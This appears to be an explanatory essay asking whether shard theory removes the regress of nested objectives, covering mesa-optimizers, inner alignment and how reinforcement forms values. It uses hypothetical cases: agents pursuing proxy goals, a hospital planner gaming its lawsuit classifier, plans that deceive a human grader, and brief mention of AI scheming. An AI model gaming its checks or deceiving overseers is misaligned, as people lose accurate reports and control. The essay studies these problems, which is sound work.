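# Whether shard theory dissolves the regress of nested objectives

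## What is the regress of nested objectives?

The regress of nested objectives is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers choose a measure of success, such as accurate prediction or high reward, and train a neural network until it scores well on it. The trained network may itself choose among options by some standard, and the developers then have to ask whether that standard matches their measure. If the network creates another system of the same kind, the same question arises about that system, and so on with no natural place to stop.

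Shard theory is an account of how reinforcement learning forms values. It describes a trained system's values as many separate influences, each active only in certain contexts. If that is right, there may be no single objective at any level to compare with the objective at the level above. This argument is a reconstruction that applies shard theory's claims to a problem other writers posed in other terms.

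### Optimizers that produce optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search and has no objective. The person who looked through possible designs and chose the cap is the optimizer. Most image classifiers, like the cap, are not optimizers in this sense. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that score well on a loss function, adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's error.

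When gradient descent produces a network that also passes the test, there are two optimizers. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and the quantity it is meant to improve, such as low loss or high reward, is the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective by which it ranks its options is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and his co-authors gloss "mesa" as Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta". Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever standard training happened to find that did well on the training data. A trained network may have no mesa-objective, since many do no searching. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network that runs the search, and Hubinger and his co-authors warn against picturing a separate agent inside it.

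In these terms, the alignment problem has two parts. Outer alignment is the match between what people want and the base objective, and inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The 2019 paper illustrates a failure of inner alignment with an agent trained on mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent earns reward for reaching a door, but an agent that seeks out red things earns the same reward on every training maze. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and some red object elsewhere.

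The main reason to define optimizers by mechanism is that behavior in training cannot distinguish an agent with the right objective from one whose objective only looks right, or either of them from a network that has no objective, only heuristics that work. The three may act very differently in new situations. Evan Hubinger explained this choice of definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses these terms and makes the same point about any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word of a text. The mesa-objective and the training cost have to agree only on the training data.

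### The levels below

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, an online post, numbers the levels at which objectives can fail to match. Level 0 is the outer alignment problem, between human values and the base objective. Level 1 is the inner alignment problem, between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Level 2 arises when the mesa-optimizer creates its own optimizer, whose objective may not match the mesa-objective.

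The post illustrates this with a maze. Gradient descent trains an agent to reach the exit, but in every training maze the exit is at position (10, 10), so the agent may learn to aim for that position instead. To find a route there, the agent may set up another procedure, which may have an even rougher objective, such as getting as far as possible from the origin. The post also gives a parallel example from evolution and takes it one step further.

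| Level | Maze | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient descent: reach the exit | Natural selection: reproductive fitness |
| 1 | Trained agent: reach (10, 10) | Humans: happiness, food, survival and so on |
| 2 | Procedure the agent creates: maximize distance from the origin | An AI that humans build: paperclips |
| 3 | – | An optimizer that arises inside that AI: unknown |

The three objectives can lead to the same place in one maze and different places in another. In a square training maze that runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10), all three are best satisfied at (10, 10), which is both the exit and the point farthest from the origin. In a maze twice as long on each side with its exit at (3, 17), the base objective is best satisfied at (3, 17), the agent's objective at (10, 10), and the route-finder's objective at (20, 20). An agent that followed its own objective would end about 10 units from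 the exit in a straight line. If the route-finder's objective determined where the agent went, the agent would end about 17 units away.

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* treats it as very unlikely that a network would create a second-level optimizer within its own weights during a single run. A second level is more likely to arise if people give a model lasting resources, such as the ability to write and execute its own programs. Even then, according to the post, trouble would come mainly from optimizers that can build another optimizer but can't control it.

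In a note added in 2023, the author called the post "pretty confused and confusing" and singled out its advice to avoid mesa-optimizers altogether. That no longer seemed a coherent aim, and it sounded to the author like never building powerful AI. The author still credited the post with coming close to important problems such as robust delegation (roughly, how one agent can hand work to another and still get what it wanted). So the numbered levels are useful for describing a possible structure, but the post offers stories, not evidence, that real systems have it.

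A related structure appears in recursive self-improvement, where an AI system helps build its own successors, so the levels follow one another in time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when one version of an improvement process selects the next, any guarantee that held for the old version needs checking again for the new one. Formal results on goal preservation exist for idealized agents, but it is an open question whether anything similar holds for processes built on language models over long sequences of revisions.

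### Three questions in one

Writers easily confuse three questions about the chain. The matching question is whether each level's objective matches the one above. The ownership question is which level's objective is the system's own. The explanation question is whether it explains anything to say that a system pursues X because an inner part of it pursues X. These questions can have different answers.

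The matching question is inner alignment, asked repeatedly. It takes for granted that both levels have objectives definite enough to compare.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that once training ends, a network's output no longer depends on the base objective, so a mesa-optimizer's behavior in unfamiliar situations should follow its mesa-objective. The same reasoning seems to apply at lower levels. If a mesa-optimizer hands its decisions to an optimizer that it created, the output depends on that optimizer's objective, which then becomes the better candidate for what the system is "really" after. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* observes that people at the top have little reason to care which of the lower objectives wins, because either way the system is optimizing for something other than the base objective. The difference would still matter a good deal to anyone trying to predict the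 system's behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues separate the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in the trivial sense that its objective is to do whatever it does. In a strong optimizer the two should roughly coincide, but *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a case where they don't. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for a number of operation plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches using an internal objective, as the 2019 definition requires, but its behavior depends as much on which plans the language model tends to propose as on the classifier's score. Asking for vastly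 more plans turns up ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate, rather than making the system skilled at avoiding lawsuits.

Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, the view that goals are fundamental and cause behavior. They prefer goal reductionism, on which talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behavior, and a trained AI has a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate. If they are right, the ownership question often has no answer below the level of behavior. The hospital example alone does not establish their view, because it is a thought experiment whose result depends on a scorer that learned from the surface features of past plans. A system that scored plans by accurately predicting their consequences would be less likely to fail in this way.

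The explanation question is much older than machine learning. Philosophers of mind know it as the problem of the homunculus, the little man in the head. abramdemski's *Homunculus Fallacy* defines the fallacy as explaining agency or consciousness by appeal to a module that solves that same problem. In the stock example, vision is explained by saying that the eye records an image, nerves carry it to the brain, and something in the brain "sees" it. This leaves seeing as mysterious as before, because we can ask how that something sees.

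The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that inner homunculi don't lead to an infinite regress if each level is less clever than the one above. In his earlier scheme, which he recalls in *Competition in the brain* (2008), a designer splits an intelligent task among less clever parts, then splits those again, until the parts only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. By 2008 he thought he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and influence, so even very simple parts may have something like interests.

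Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, thought that whether a part must be less capable than the whole depends on what one wants to explain. A part with the same ability as the whole can explain a particular event, as when an animal digests its meal because a parasite in its gut digests it, but it cannot explain what digestion is. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, goes further and denies that ascribing one capacity to both a whole and its parts is a fallacy. Scientists often do this, as when they say that a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. On her account, they need some familiarity with the capacity and an objective standard for telling when something has it.

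Applied to the maze, this gives the mesa-objective a modest explanatory role. "The agent went to the red object because its search ranks plans by redness" explains that move and predicts what the agent will do when the doors are blue. The 2019 definition also provides something like the standard Figdor asks for, since it specifies what to look for inside the network. The explanation need not be circular, because one component proposes plans, another predicts where they lead, a third assigns numbers, and none of them pursues anything on its own. Sober's point applies if someone instead explains the agent's pursuit of red things by a smaller agent inside it that wants red things. That gives the move a cause but does not explain what pursuing is. The chain of nested objectives does not by itself involve this mistake, because its levels are connected by one optimizer producing another. The mistake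 arises when people redescribe the optimizer that was produced as a little person inside the one that produced it.

### How far can an objective drift?

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* compares the chain to a game of telephone, with each objective less correlated with the base objective than the one before. Human happiness is still somewhat correlated with reproductive success, but a universe full of paperclips is not correlated with it at all. The post gives no numbers, but a simple model shows what the comparison implies.

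Let O₀ be the base objective, viewed as a score that it assigns to each situation in some fixed collection of situations, and rescale every objective to have mean zero and variance one. Suppose each new objective is a blend of the one above and a fresh error:

O₁ = 0.9 × O₀ + 0.436 × e₁

The weight 0.436 is the square root of 1 − 0.81, which keeps the variance at one, and the correlation between O₁ and O₀ is 0.9. Build O₂ from O₁ and O₃ from O₂ in the same way. If each error is uncorrelated with every objective above it, the correlations multiply:

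- one level down: 0.9
- two levels down: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- three levels down: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

With a correlation of 0.73, the base objective accounts for only about 53% of the variation in the third objective, although no single step looked alarming. The correlation falls below 0.5 at the seventh level.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the errors are independent. If each neighboring pair still has a correlation of 0.9 but the errors depend on one another, the third level's correlation with the base objective can be anywhere from 0.22 to 1. It is lowest when every step errs in the same direction, as might happen if each optimizer passes on a shared bias. It is highest when later errors cancel earlier ones, for instance because someone keeps correcting new systems against the original standard. Comparing neighbors is therefore a poor check on drift from the base objective.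 For this reason, *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for keeping AI systems aligned while they improve themselves, measures drift from the initial model instead of the previous one, so that noisy changes between cycles do not hide cumulative drift.

The figure also depends on where one measures it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines the correlation between a proxy reward and the true one over the situations that a base policy, an existing way of behaving, tends to visit. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, so speed is a correlated proxy for what the designer wants. A policy that optimizes speed can still do worse on the true reward than ordinary human drivers, because it leaves the conditions where the correlation held. Many different proxies share any given correlation, so Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating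 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train agents to do as well as possible under the worst of them. A correlation of 0.73 over familiar situations therefore does not mean that a system is 73% aligned, and under strong optimization the result could be much worse than one would expect from that number.

### What keeps the chain going

The claim is that the chain of nested objectives is open-ended. Whatever level it has reached, another could follow, and a solution at one level does not automatically cover the next. The chain need not be infinite, since real systems run on finite hardware for a finite time. *It Can't Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down*, a post presented as raw thinking, describes this as a dilemma. An optimizer that beats its creator is itself an optimizer, so it may in turn lose to something it creates. Either the process reaches a stable optimizer, whose creations never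 beat it, or control can keep changing hands. The post tentatively suggests that a stable optimizer would have had to solve the alignment problem for itself.

The chain of nested objectives continues only if each link adds a new optimizer. If a system instead calls a calculator or looks up a table, it creates no further objective and the chain ends. There must also be no guarantee that the new objective matches the old one. A commenter on *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* proposed making inner alignment "hereditary", so that a model would know how to align whatever it creates and would pass the method on. The author thought this was possible, but that nobody yet understood it well enough to do it.

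The remaining requirement is that the objective at each level be definite enough to determine whether it matches, and this is the requirement that shard theory puts in doubt. Hubinger and colleagues also leave room for doubt in a footnote, where they assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

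## What is a shard, and how does reinforcement produce one?

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in a 2022 essay, originally as an account of what human values are and how they form in the brain. They define a shard as a set of computations that activate in certain contexts and trace back to similar reinforcement events. A reinforcement event occurs when a reward changes the learner so that some of the computations that preceded the reward become more likely to run again.

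*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward center. Credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, the person develops a friendship shard, an influence on decisions that is active in situations like those.

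"Context" in the definition means the inputs available to a computation inside the agent. A friend standing unnoticed behind someone does not activate a shard related to that friend, but a false belief that the friend is next door can. Credit assignment also depends on the agent's internal computations. On this account, someone who burns a hand on a stove while convinced they are riding a bicycle would become averse to bicycles, because they were thinking about cycling when the pain came. Simple behaviorism, which ties reward and punishment to outward behavior, would predict an aversion to touching stoves.

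The term "shard" covers more than "value" does in ordinary speech. Pope and Turner speak of a donut shard, though few people would list donuts among their values. The definition groups computations by the reinforcement that produced them, and what they do now may differ from what they did then. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang (2023) imagines a person who develops a desire to see apples at a time when that desire leads to plenty of apples. Later the person also comes to value art, and the two desires together lead them to buy art that shows apples.

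### What the theory assumes about the brain

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

- Most of its circuits start out close to random and take shape through learning. The genome does not specify them in detail.
- The brain does self-supervised learning, which means that it predicts parts of its own input and adjusts when the predictions are wrong. Guessing what is at the edge of one's vision before looking there would be an example.
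- The brain does reinforcement learning. Reward circuits that the genome does specify strengthen the computations that came before a reward.

If the concept of a friend is learned, evolution could not have fixed in advance where in the brain it forms, so the genome has no easy way to attach a preference to it. The genome can only attach reward to simple signals, such as sugar on the tongue. Lang adds that people value many things that did not exist while humans were evolving, such as photographs of their past, but agrees with the assumption only tentatively. Evolution may have built tricks into the brain's starting structure that would be hard to reproduce in a machine.

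Twin studies and genetic predictors attribute part of the variation in people's political attitudes and biases to their genes, which sounds like the hardcoding that shard theory denies. Its defenders answer that mathematical skill is heritable too, and that evolution probably did not hardcode mathematics. Genes could act by changing how well a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect. Heritability is therefore compatible with learning from scratch, but that doesn't settle how much of human values comes from learning.

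The difficulty matters less for AI because programmers do start networks from random weights and train them by prediction and reinforcement, whether or not brains develop this way. Language models are a mixed case, because developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a network that has already learned many human concepts by learning to predict text.

### From reflex to planner

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that comes to like juice. The baby starts with a few inborn reflexes and little else to guide it. When juice first reaches its tongue, the sugar activates hardwired reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that ran just before. One of these is roughly "if there is juice in front of me, grab it and drink". That computation is then more likely to run the next time juice is in view, and it gets stronger if it leads to juice again.

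David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview, uses the example of a lollipop to explain how shards form and suggests how crude credit assignment could be. The rule might be to strengthen everything that ran in the last 30 seconds except what was already running before that. This rule also strengthens random twitches, but twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so it doesn't keep strengthening them, and they survive at most as something like tics. Reaching for a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field leads to sugar fairly often, so the rule keeps strengthening it. Computations can also form chains. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to trigger the reach, credit assignment strengthens the crying too. Udell calls these small computations subshards, and on this account a typical shard is a chain of many of them.

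Meanwhile the baby is learning a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the effects of the baby's own actions. Suppose the world model places some juice behind the baby, out of sight. The baby happens to turn around, sees the juice, and the older reflex takes over. Because turning came before the reward, credit assignment strengthens turning around when the world model places juice behind the baby. A belief about where the juice is can now trigger the behavior, which previously required seeing the juice.

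A crude planner develops next. The baby can already predict what its movements will bring into view, so making a movement because of its predicted effect is only a small step further. A computation such as "if the world model predicts that this movement will bring juice into view, make the movement" is reinforced like any other.

By this time the baby has other shards as well, perhaps one for a friendly adult. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and the adult may get neither, and learning tends to remove plans that undo themselves. The planner therefore has to settle on one course of action under several influences, which Pope and Turner call bids. The juice shard bids for a plan when it is active and affects the planner in ways that made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, perhaps by bringing a memory of drinking juice to attention. If no such influence has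 ever occurred and been reinforced, there is no reason to expect it from the juice shard now.

On this view, most shards do no searching of their own. Pope and Turner estimate that most are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. These shards would not count as optimizers under the 2019 definition, which requires a search over options, though the planner is a better candidate.

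### Why the shard concerns juice

The baby can form a juice shard without any concept of reward. When sugar sets off the reward circuitry, credit assignment can strengthen only computations that the brain was running, and those responded to juice, where it was and how to reach it. Udell notes that a shard cannot be sensitive to a concept that the network does not represent anywhere. The resulting shard, though shaped by reward, therefore steers toward juice as the baby's world model represents it.

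In shard theory, this is the usual outcome, but there can be exceptions. Some shards may steer toward a raw sensation, such as sweetness. An agent that understood its own reward signal could also form a shard around it, if thoughts about the signal regularly came before reward. Shard theorists think such a shard is unlikely to drive most of an agent's behavior, which is what they mean by saying that reward is not the optimization target.

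### The machine-learning version

The closest counterpart in machine learning is policy-gradient training. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in the agent's current situation and gives each available action a probability. The agent samples an action from these probabilities and receives a reward, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's weights. In its plainest form the rule is:

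new weights = old weights + step size × reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took. The gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely in that situation and in others that the network treats as similar, while a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

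Lang connects this rule to shards in words. Reinforcement strengthens each computation in a specific context, and the computation activates again only in contexts that resemble it, so most shards are inactive most of the time. When several are active at once, each one bids, in this version, by adding a number to the score of each action it favors. The network's last layer sums these numbers for each action, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials.

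In a small example, an agent has two actions, reaching for juice and turning to an adult. Its one input feature, "juice visible", is 1 when juice is in view and 0 otherwise. Each action has one weight, and the action's score is that weight times the feature. All weights start at zero, so both actions have probability 0.5. With juice in view, the agent happens to reach for it and earns a reward of 1. The step size is 1.

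For a softmax policy, the gradient for the chosen action's weight is one minus its probability, times the feature. For the other action's weight it is minus that action's probability, times the feature. The update gives:

- reach: 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5
- turn: 0 + 1 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.5

With juice in view, the scores are now 0.5 and −0.5, so the probability of reaching is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73. With no juice in view, the feature is 0, both scores are still 0, and the probability stays at 0.5. One reward has produced an influence on decisions that applies only when juice is in view.

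Reward sets the size of the update but is not part of the policy. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to about 0.88, and the policy would still consist of two weights on "juice visible". If the developers set every reward after the original update to zero, this rule would stop changing the weights, and the agent would keep reaching for visible juice 73% of the time. Lang makes the same point about a reward function that never rewards anything, but notes that the result depends on the algorithm.

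We can get two influences by adding a second feature, "adult visible", with its own weights. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching on a second occasion when only juice is in view, and another reward of 1 for turning to the adult when only the adult is in view. The table shows the resulting behavior.

| In view | Score for reaching minus score for turning | Probability of reaching |
|---|---|---|
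| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| Juice only | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| Adult only | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In the last row the two influences add, and juice has the larger share because it was reinforced more. No training event involved juice and an adult together, so the behavior in that row follows entirely from influences that formed separately.

The plain rule also reinforces whichever rewarded action the agent happened to sample. If the agent had sampled turning to the adult in that first event and earned the same reward, turning would have gone up to 0.73. Early accidents can have lasting effects, and shard theorists expect an agent's values to depend heavily on the order of its experiences. Many algorithms reduce the effect by comparing each reward with the expected reward.

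The example keeps the two influences separate by assumption, because it gives each feature its own weights. A deep network shares weights across situations, and reinforcement might adjust one tangled circuit that handles all of them. Or the network might work out a single action from its inputs and take it, without competing influences toward other actions. As a claim about networks, shard theory predicts fairly independent subnetworks, each making behavior that earned reward in the past more likely, and this could turn out to be false. The theory also fits some training methods better than others. Lang finds it natural for plain policy gradients, but points out that MuZero, a system that learns a model of its environment, appears to search for actions that it predicts will have high value.

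### Utility maximizers, subagents and shards

Shard theory differs from two other models of an agent. The most familiar model is the single utility maximizer, which has one consistent ranking of outcomes and picks the action it expects to do best by that ranking. The other model treats the agent as a set of subagents, each with its own ranking, and uses some procedure to combine their preferences.

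| | Single utility maximizer | Rational subagents | Shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives choices | One ranking of outcomes | Several rankings | Many influences, some no more than reflexes |
| When it applies | Always | Usually always | Only in contexts that activate it |
| Where it comes from | Often assumed to match the reward | Learning or inborn drives | Past reinforcement |
| Where planning happens | In the agent as a whole | In each subagent | In a planner that receives bids |

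Inconsistent behavior alone does not decide between these models, because an observer can always write down some elaborate ranking that fits what the baby did, even when it wavers between the adult and the bottle. The models differ more in what they predict for new situations. An agent that ranked outcomes by how much juice they contained would go looking for juice when it saw none. The agent in the worked example would not, because nothing in its training connected an empty scene with juice.

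Udell gives the example of a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Several shards together keep the person away from anything that suggests alcohol, because it would activate the alcohol shard. When a drink turns up anyway, the alcohol shard activates and takes over. Someone with one stable ranking of outcomes would have no reason to avoid a drink they would rank highest once they saw it.

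Shards are harder to distinguish from subagents, because in some subagent models, some subagents are inactive most of the time or only carry out habits. Conversely, Udell thinks large, intelligent shards are best modeled as players in a negotiation. On this view, shards are the form a utility function takes in a trained agent of limited size. A full ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain, but a few shards can each represent one term of the utility function. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would look roughly like a utility maximizer. Udell's version therefore keeps a single objective as the limit that better negotiation would approach, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use shards to do away with that objective.

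### Does "shard" mean anything definite?

Nobody has supplied a procedure for listing the shards in a trained network, and critics inside and outside the research program have objected to this. Lang finds the definition very broad when applied to policy-gradient training, and has trouble getting predictions from it that are both testable and not obvious. For example, the claim that actions become more likely after a reward follows directly from the update rule. Lang also defines shards by computations that *were useful* in steering toward reward, but credit assignment strengthens useless actions that happen to come just before a reward as well. By definition these belong to no shard, and there is no stated way to tell them apart from shards. In a comment under the post, Lang passes on another complaint, that the theory has no specific account of what form bids take, how much weight each shard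 has, or how the planner turns the bids into one action.

Other critics think the theory mostly gives new names to old ideas. Machine-learning researchers often assume that networks are collections of heuristics, and accounts of the brain as many competing parts are older still. Some readers noticed that the theory closely matches the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish. Regions of its brain each signal for one action, such as fleeing or mating, and another structure selects the strongest signal. Supporters take the match as independent confirmation, while critics take it as evidence that shard theorists reinvented something neuroscientists already knew.

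Any policy can be cut into fragments, even that of a perfect utility maximizer. If "made of shards" means only this, every agent is made of shards, and we can't infer from the phrase whether an agent has a single objective. The argument about nested objectives needs a stronger sense, in which shards are separate influences inside the network that do not add up to one ranking of outcomes.

Turner has conceded part of this criticism. Lang reports that Turner thinks calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake, and Lang prefers to treat it as a way of thinking that pushes people to say how training builds particular computations. Turner responds to the charge of renaming by saying that "heuristics" usually suggests a collection of shallow statistical tricks, while shard theory is about heuristics that interlock and from which planning and intelligence gradually develop. Turner also experimented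 on a small maze-solving network, partly to find a more mechanistic definition.

The uncertainty persisted in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion from March 2026. One participant thought the theory describes fairly well how current language models make decisions but is "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to more capable ones. Another could not tell whether the theory is supposed to still hold after a goal-directed shard takes control of the agent.

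One proposal would let a program search for shards. Researchers would record the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights, then use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks data down into a small number of recurring components, to find groups of similar changes. Each component would count as a shard. This replaces the definition's "similar reinforcement events" with similar weight updates, which a program can compare. However, updates to large networks take up a great deal of memory and may not break down into a few components. Researchers would also need to test whether each component acts as a separate influence in its own contexts after training.

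## Why would shard theory remove the objective at each level?

The argument that shard theory ends the regress of nested objectives has four premises:

1. The regress needs an objective at every level that is definite enough to compare with the one above.
2. Reward and loss shape a trained system, but they do not thereby become its goal.
3. Reinforcement does not, by default, give the system any other single goal. It builds many influences, each active in certain contexts.
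4. If no common ranking of outcomes lies behind these influences, the level below has nothing to match.

If all four hold, there is often no fact about whether a trained system's objective matches the one above it, and the system often has no single objective that anything it builds could match.

Hubinger and colleagues rely on the first premise when they define inner alignment as a match between two objectives. Turner argues for the second. Lang lists the second and third among shard theory's claims in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. Belrose and Pope come close to the fourth in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they deny that an AI has a true underlying goal. But they are arguing against the fear that AI systems will scheme, meaning hide their aims from the people who oversee them. Turner is arguing against splitting alignment into an outer and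 an inner problem, which he thinks makes alignment harder than it needs to be. The step from these claims to the end of the regress is a reconstruction.

### Reward as a chisel

Turner compares reward to a chisel. Just as a chisel does not look like the statue it makes, a reward function need not describe the values developers want an agent to have. Reward changes the network a little at a time. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give the first treat when the dog lifts its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake.

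Pope makes the same point about loss. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, only to make fewer errors in predicting text. But a user can easily prompt GPT-3 to pick hard examples for its own future training, which raises its error.

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as a search for the policy that earns the most reward, and mathematicians have proved that some algorithms find it. These proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that a person who kept trying every action would have to become a drug addict, since drugs are highly rewarding, but people can decline to try them.

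Human beings are also Turner's main evidence that goals can differ from the reward that produced them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to activate the reward circuitry that shaped his loyalty. Turner counts the human case as roughly one bit of evidence against the outer and inner framework, enough to move someone from even odds to two to one against it. The human case is hard to interpret, because what people come to value also becomes rewarding to them. Turner, for example, grew fond of geese after playing a video game about a goose with his girlfriend, and now finds it rewarding to think about geese.

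The argument also applies to the base objective. Suppose one reward function rewards an agent for reaching doors and another for reaching red things. In mazes where the doors are the only red things, the two functions give identical rewards, so with the same starting weights and random choices they produce exactly the same agent. Nothing in its training makes either function the objective that the agent should have matched. The developers' intentions might decide it, but the developers may never have considered doors of other colors.

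Reward functions and goals also apply to different things. A reward function scores what sensors record, while a goal about the world concerns the world's actual state. Write x for the record and s for the state. To say that a reward function R stands for a goal O, we need a model P(s | x) of how likely each state is, given the record:

R(x) = sum over all s of P(s | x) × O(s)

Suppose the reward is 1 when a camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. If such images always come from real diamonds, the goal "there is a diamond" fits. If half come from fakes, the formula gives 0.5 for that goal, so that goal no longer fits. The goal "the camera shows a diamond" fits either way. The reward function does not contain the model, so it cannot determine which goal it stands for.

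Gradient descent still improves the base objective, but if Turner is right, that number does not state a goal that the trained system ought to have. The outer alignment question was whether the base objective matches what people want. Turner would ask instead whether a given series of updates will produce values that people want. This leaves one comparison, between people's wishes and the system's values, where Hubinger and colleagues had two. The chisel argument therefore removes only one level of the regress, and ending the regress depends on the claim that reinforcement installs no single goal.

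### Actors and graders

A grader is a component that scores plans or outcomes, while an actor chooses what to do without consulting such a score. According to Lang, people who picture a grader inside a trained agent tend to imagine either an agent that cares about the output of its reward function or a mesa-optimizer with its own objective. Shard theorists think that policy-gradient training by default produces generalizations of the contextual drives that led to reward in the past, rather than either kind of grader.

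Lang describes how such an agent could reach distant rewards without representing them. Training strengthens an action that leads to a reward and then the actions that lead up to it, as with the crying and reaching in the lollipop example. The strengthened actions form a tree, with the rewarded action as the trunk and the actions leading to it as branches. In a maze, the agent would reach the door by turning left at one corner and right at the next, doing at each corner what has worked there before. No part of the agent needs to rank outcomes by whether it gets out.

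Turner prefers actors for a practical reason. Suppose an agent picks plans by how many diamonds a particular smart person would expect from them. The highest-rated plan may be one that deceives the person, and the more thoroughly the agent searches, the more likely it is to find such a plan. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real tasks always have such weaknesses. An agent that bases its decisions on the presence of diamonds has no reason to look for weaknesses in a grader. Likewise, someone planning a fun evening may choose the plan that feels best, but they want to have fun that evening, not to feel good about the plan.

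Lang neither accepts nor rejects the claim that training makes actors, partly because planners like MuZero's appear to contain a grader.

Even if training makes only actors, the regress may remain, because actors may still have goals. Turner hopes for an agent that reliably goes to diamonds in every situation it could realistically reach. That agent may contain no score for diamonds, in which case it is not a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, but people can still say what it is after and whether they want that. So the argument needs shards in the stronger sense, as influences that do not add up to one ranking.

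Belrose and Pope give two reasons to expect this. The first is that an agent with a separate place for its goal, and general machinery that could pursue any goal put there, would have to keep information it needs only for other goals. Training on one set of tasks usually works better if the whole network specializes in them. This makes a swappable goal unlikely, but a specialized network could still pursue one fixed goal.

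Their second reason draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at a fly could be aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well, so natural selection could not have favored one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that the frog has no precise aim for selection to choose. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

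The same could be true of the agent that seeks either doors or red things, but the frog example doesn't fully support their conclusion. It shows that past success doesn't determine an aim, but the frog's nervous system still might. An experimenter could roll a black pellet past the frog. If the frog snaps at pellets as readily as at flies, "small dark moving things" describes its aim better than "flies" does. One description of an aim can therefore be more accurate than another even if both are vague.

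The third premise also covers only systems that reinforcement has shaped. If an agent writes a route-finding program, that program may score routes explicitly, as ordinary navigation software does. The program then has a definite objective, even if the agent has no single objective for the program's score to match.

### Selection or mechanism?

LawrenceC, whose December 2022 summary presents shard theory as nine theses, agrees that agents do not always optimize reward but expects sophisticated ones to come close. Reinforcement learning selects for agents that earn more reward in training. An agent trained only in mazes with red doors can seek red things without losing reward. As developers add more kinds of task, fewer substitutes for reward work on all of them. Training should then favor agents that represent reward and optimize it directly over agents that pursue an imperfect substitute.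 LawrenceC bases this partly on work with classifiers, where rebalancing the training data is often enough to stop a network from relying on accidental cues.

LawrenceC also borrows a comparison from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Thinking of reward as what the agent optimizes is like using Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong in its details but close enough for most purposes. In this comparison, the chisel view of reward is more accurate but less convenient.

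Turner replies, in the comments under LawrenceC's summary, that selection arguments leave out the mechanism. Gradient descent depends only on what an agent does in training, so it cannot select for what the agent would do elsewhere. Similarly, a person interviewing dogsitters can reject one who steals during the interview but can't observe what the others will do alone in the house. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that aim at it.

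He also argues that training often fails to maximize reward even on its own tasks, because an agent learns only from rewards it has received. He imagines a glitch in the video game *StarCraft* that gives an enormous reward after exactly 300 precise actions. If an agent had a 50% chance of getting each action right, the chance of finding the glitch in one attempt would be about 1 in 10^90. With a 90% chance for each action, it would be about 2 in 10^14, so a billion attempts would probably not be enough. Training also makes the agent's existing strategies more habitual, which lowers the chance further.

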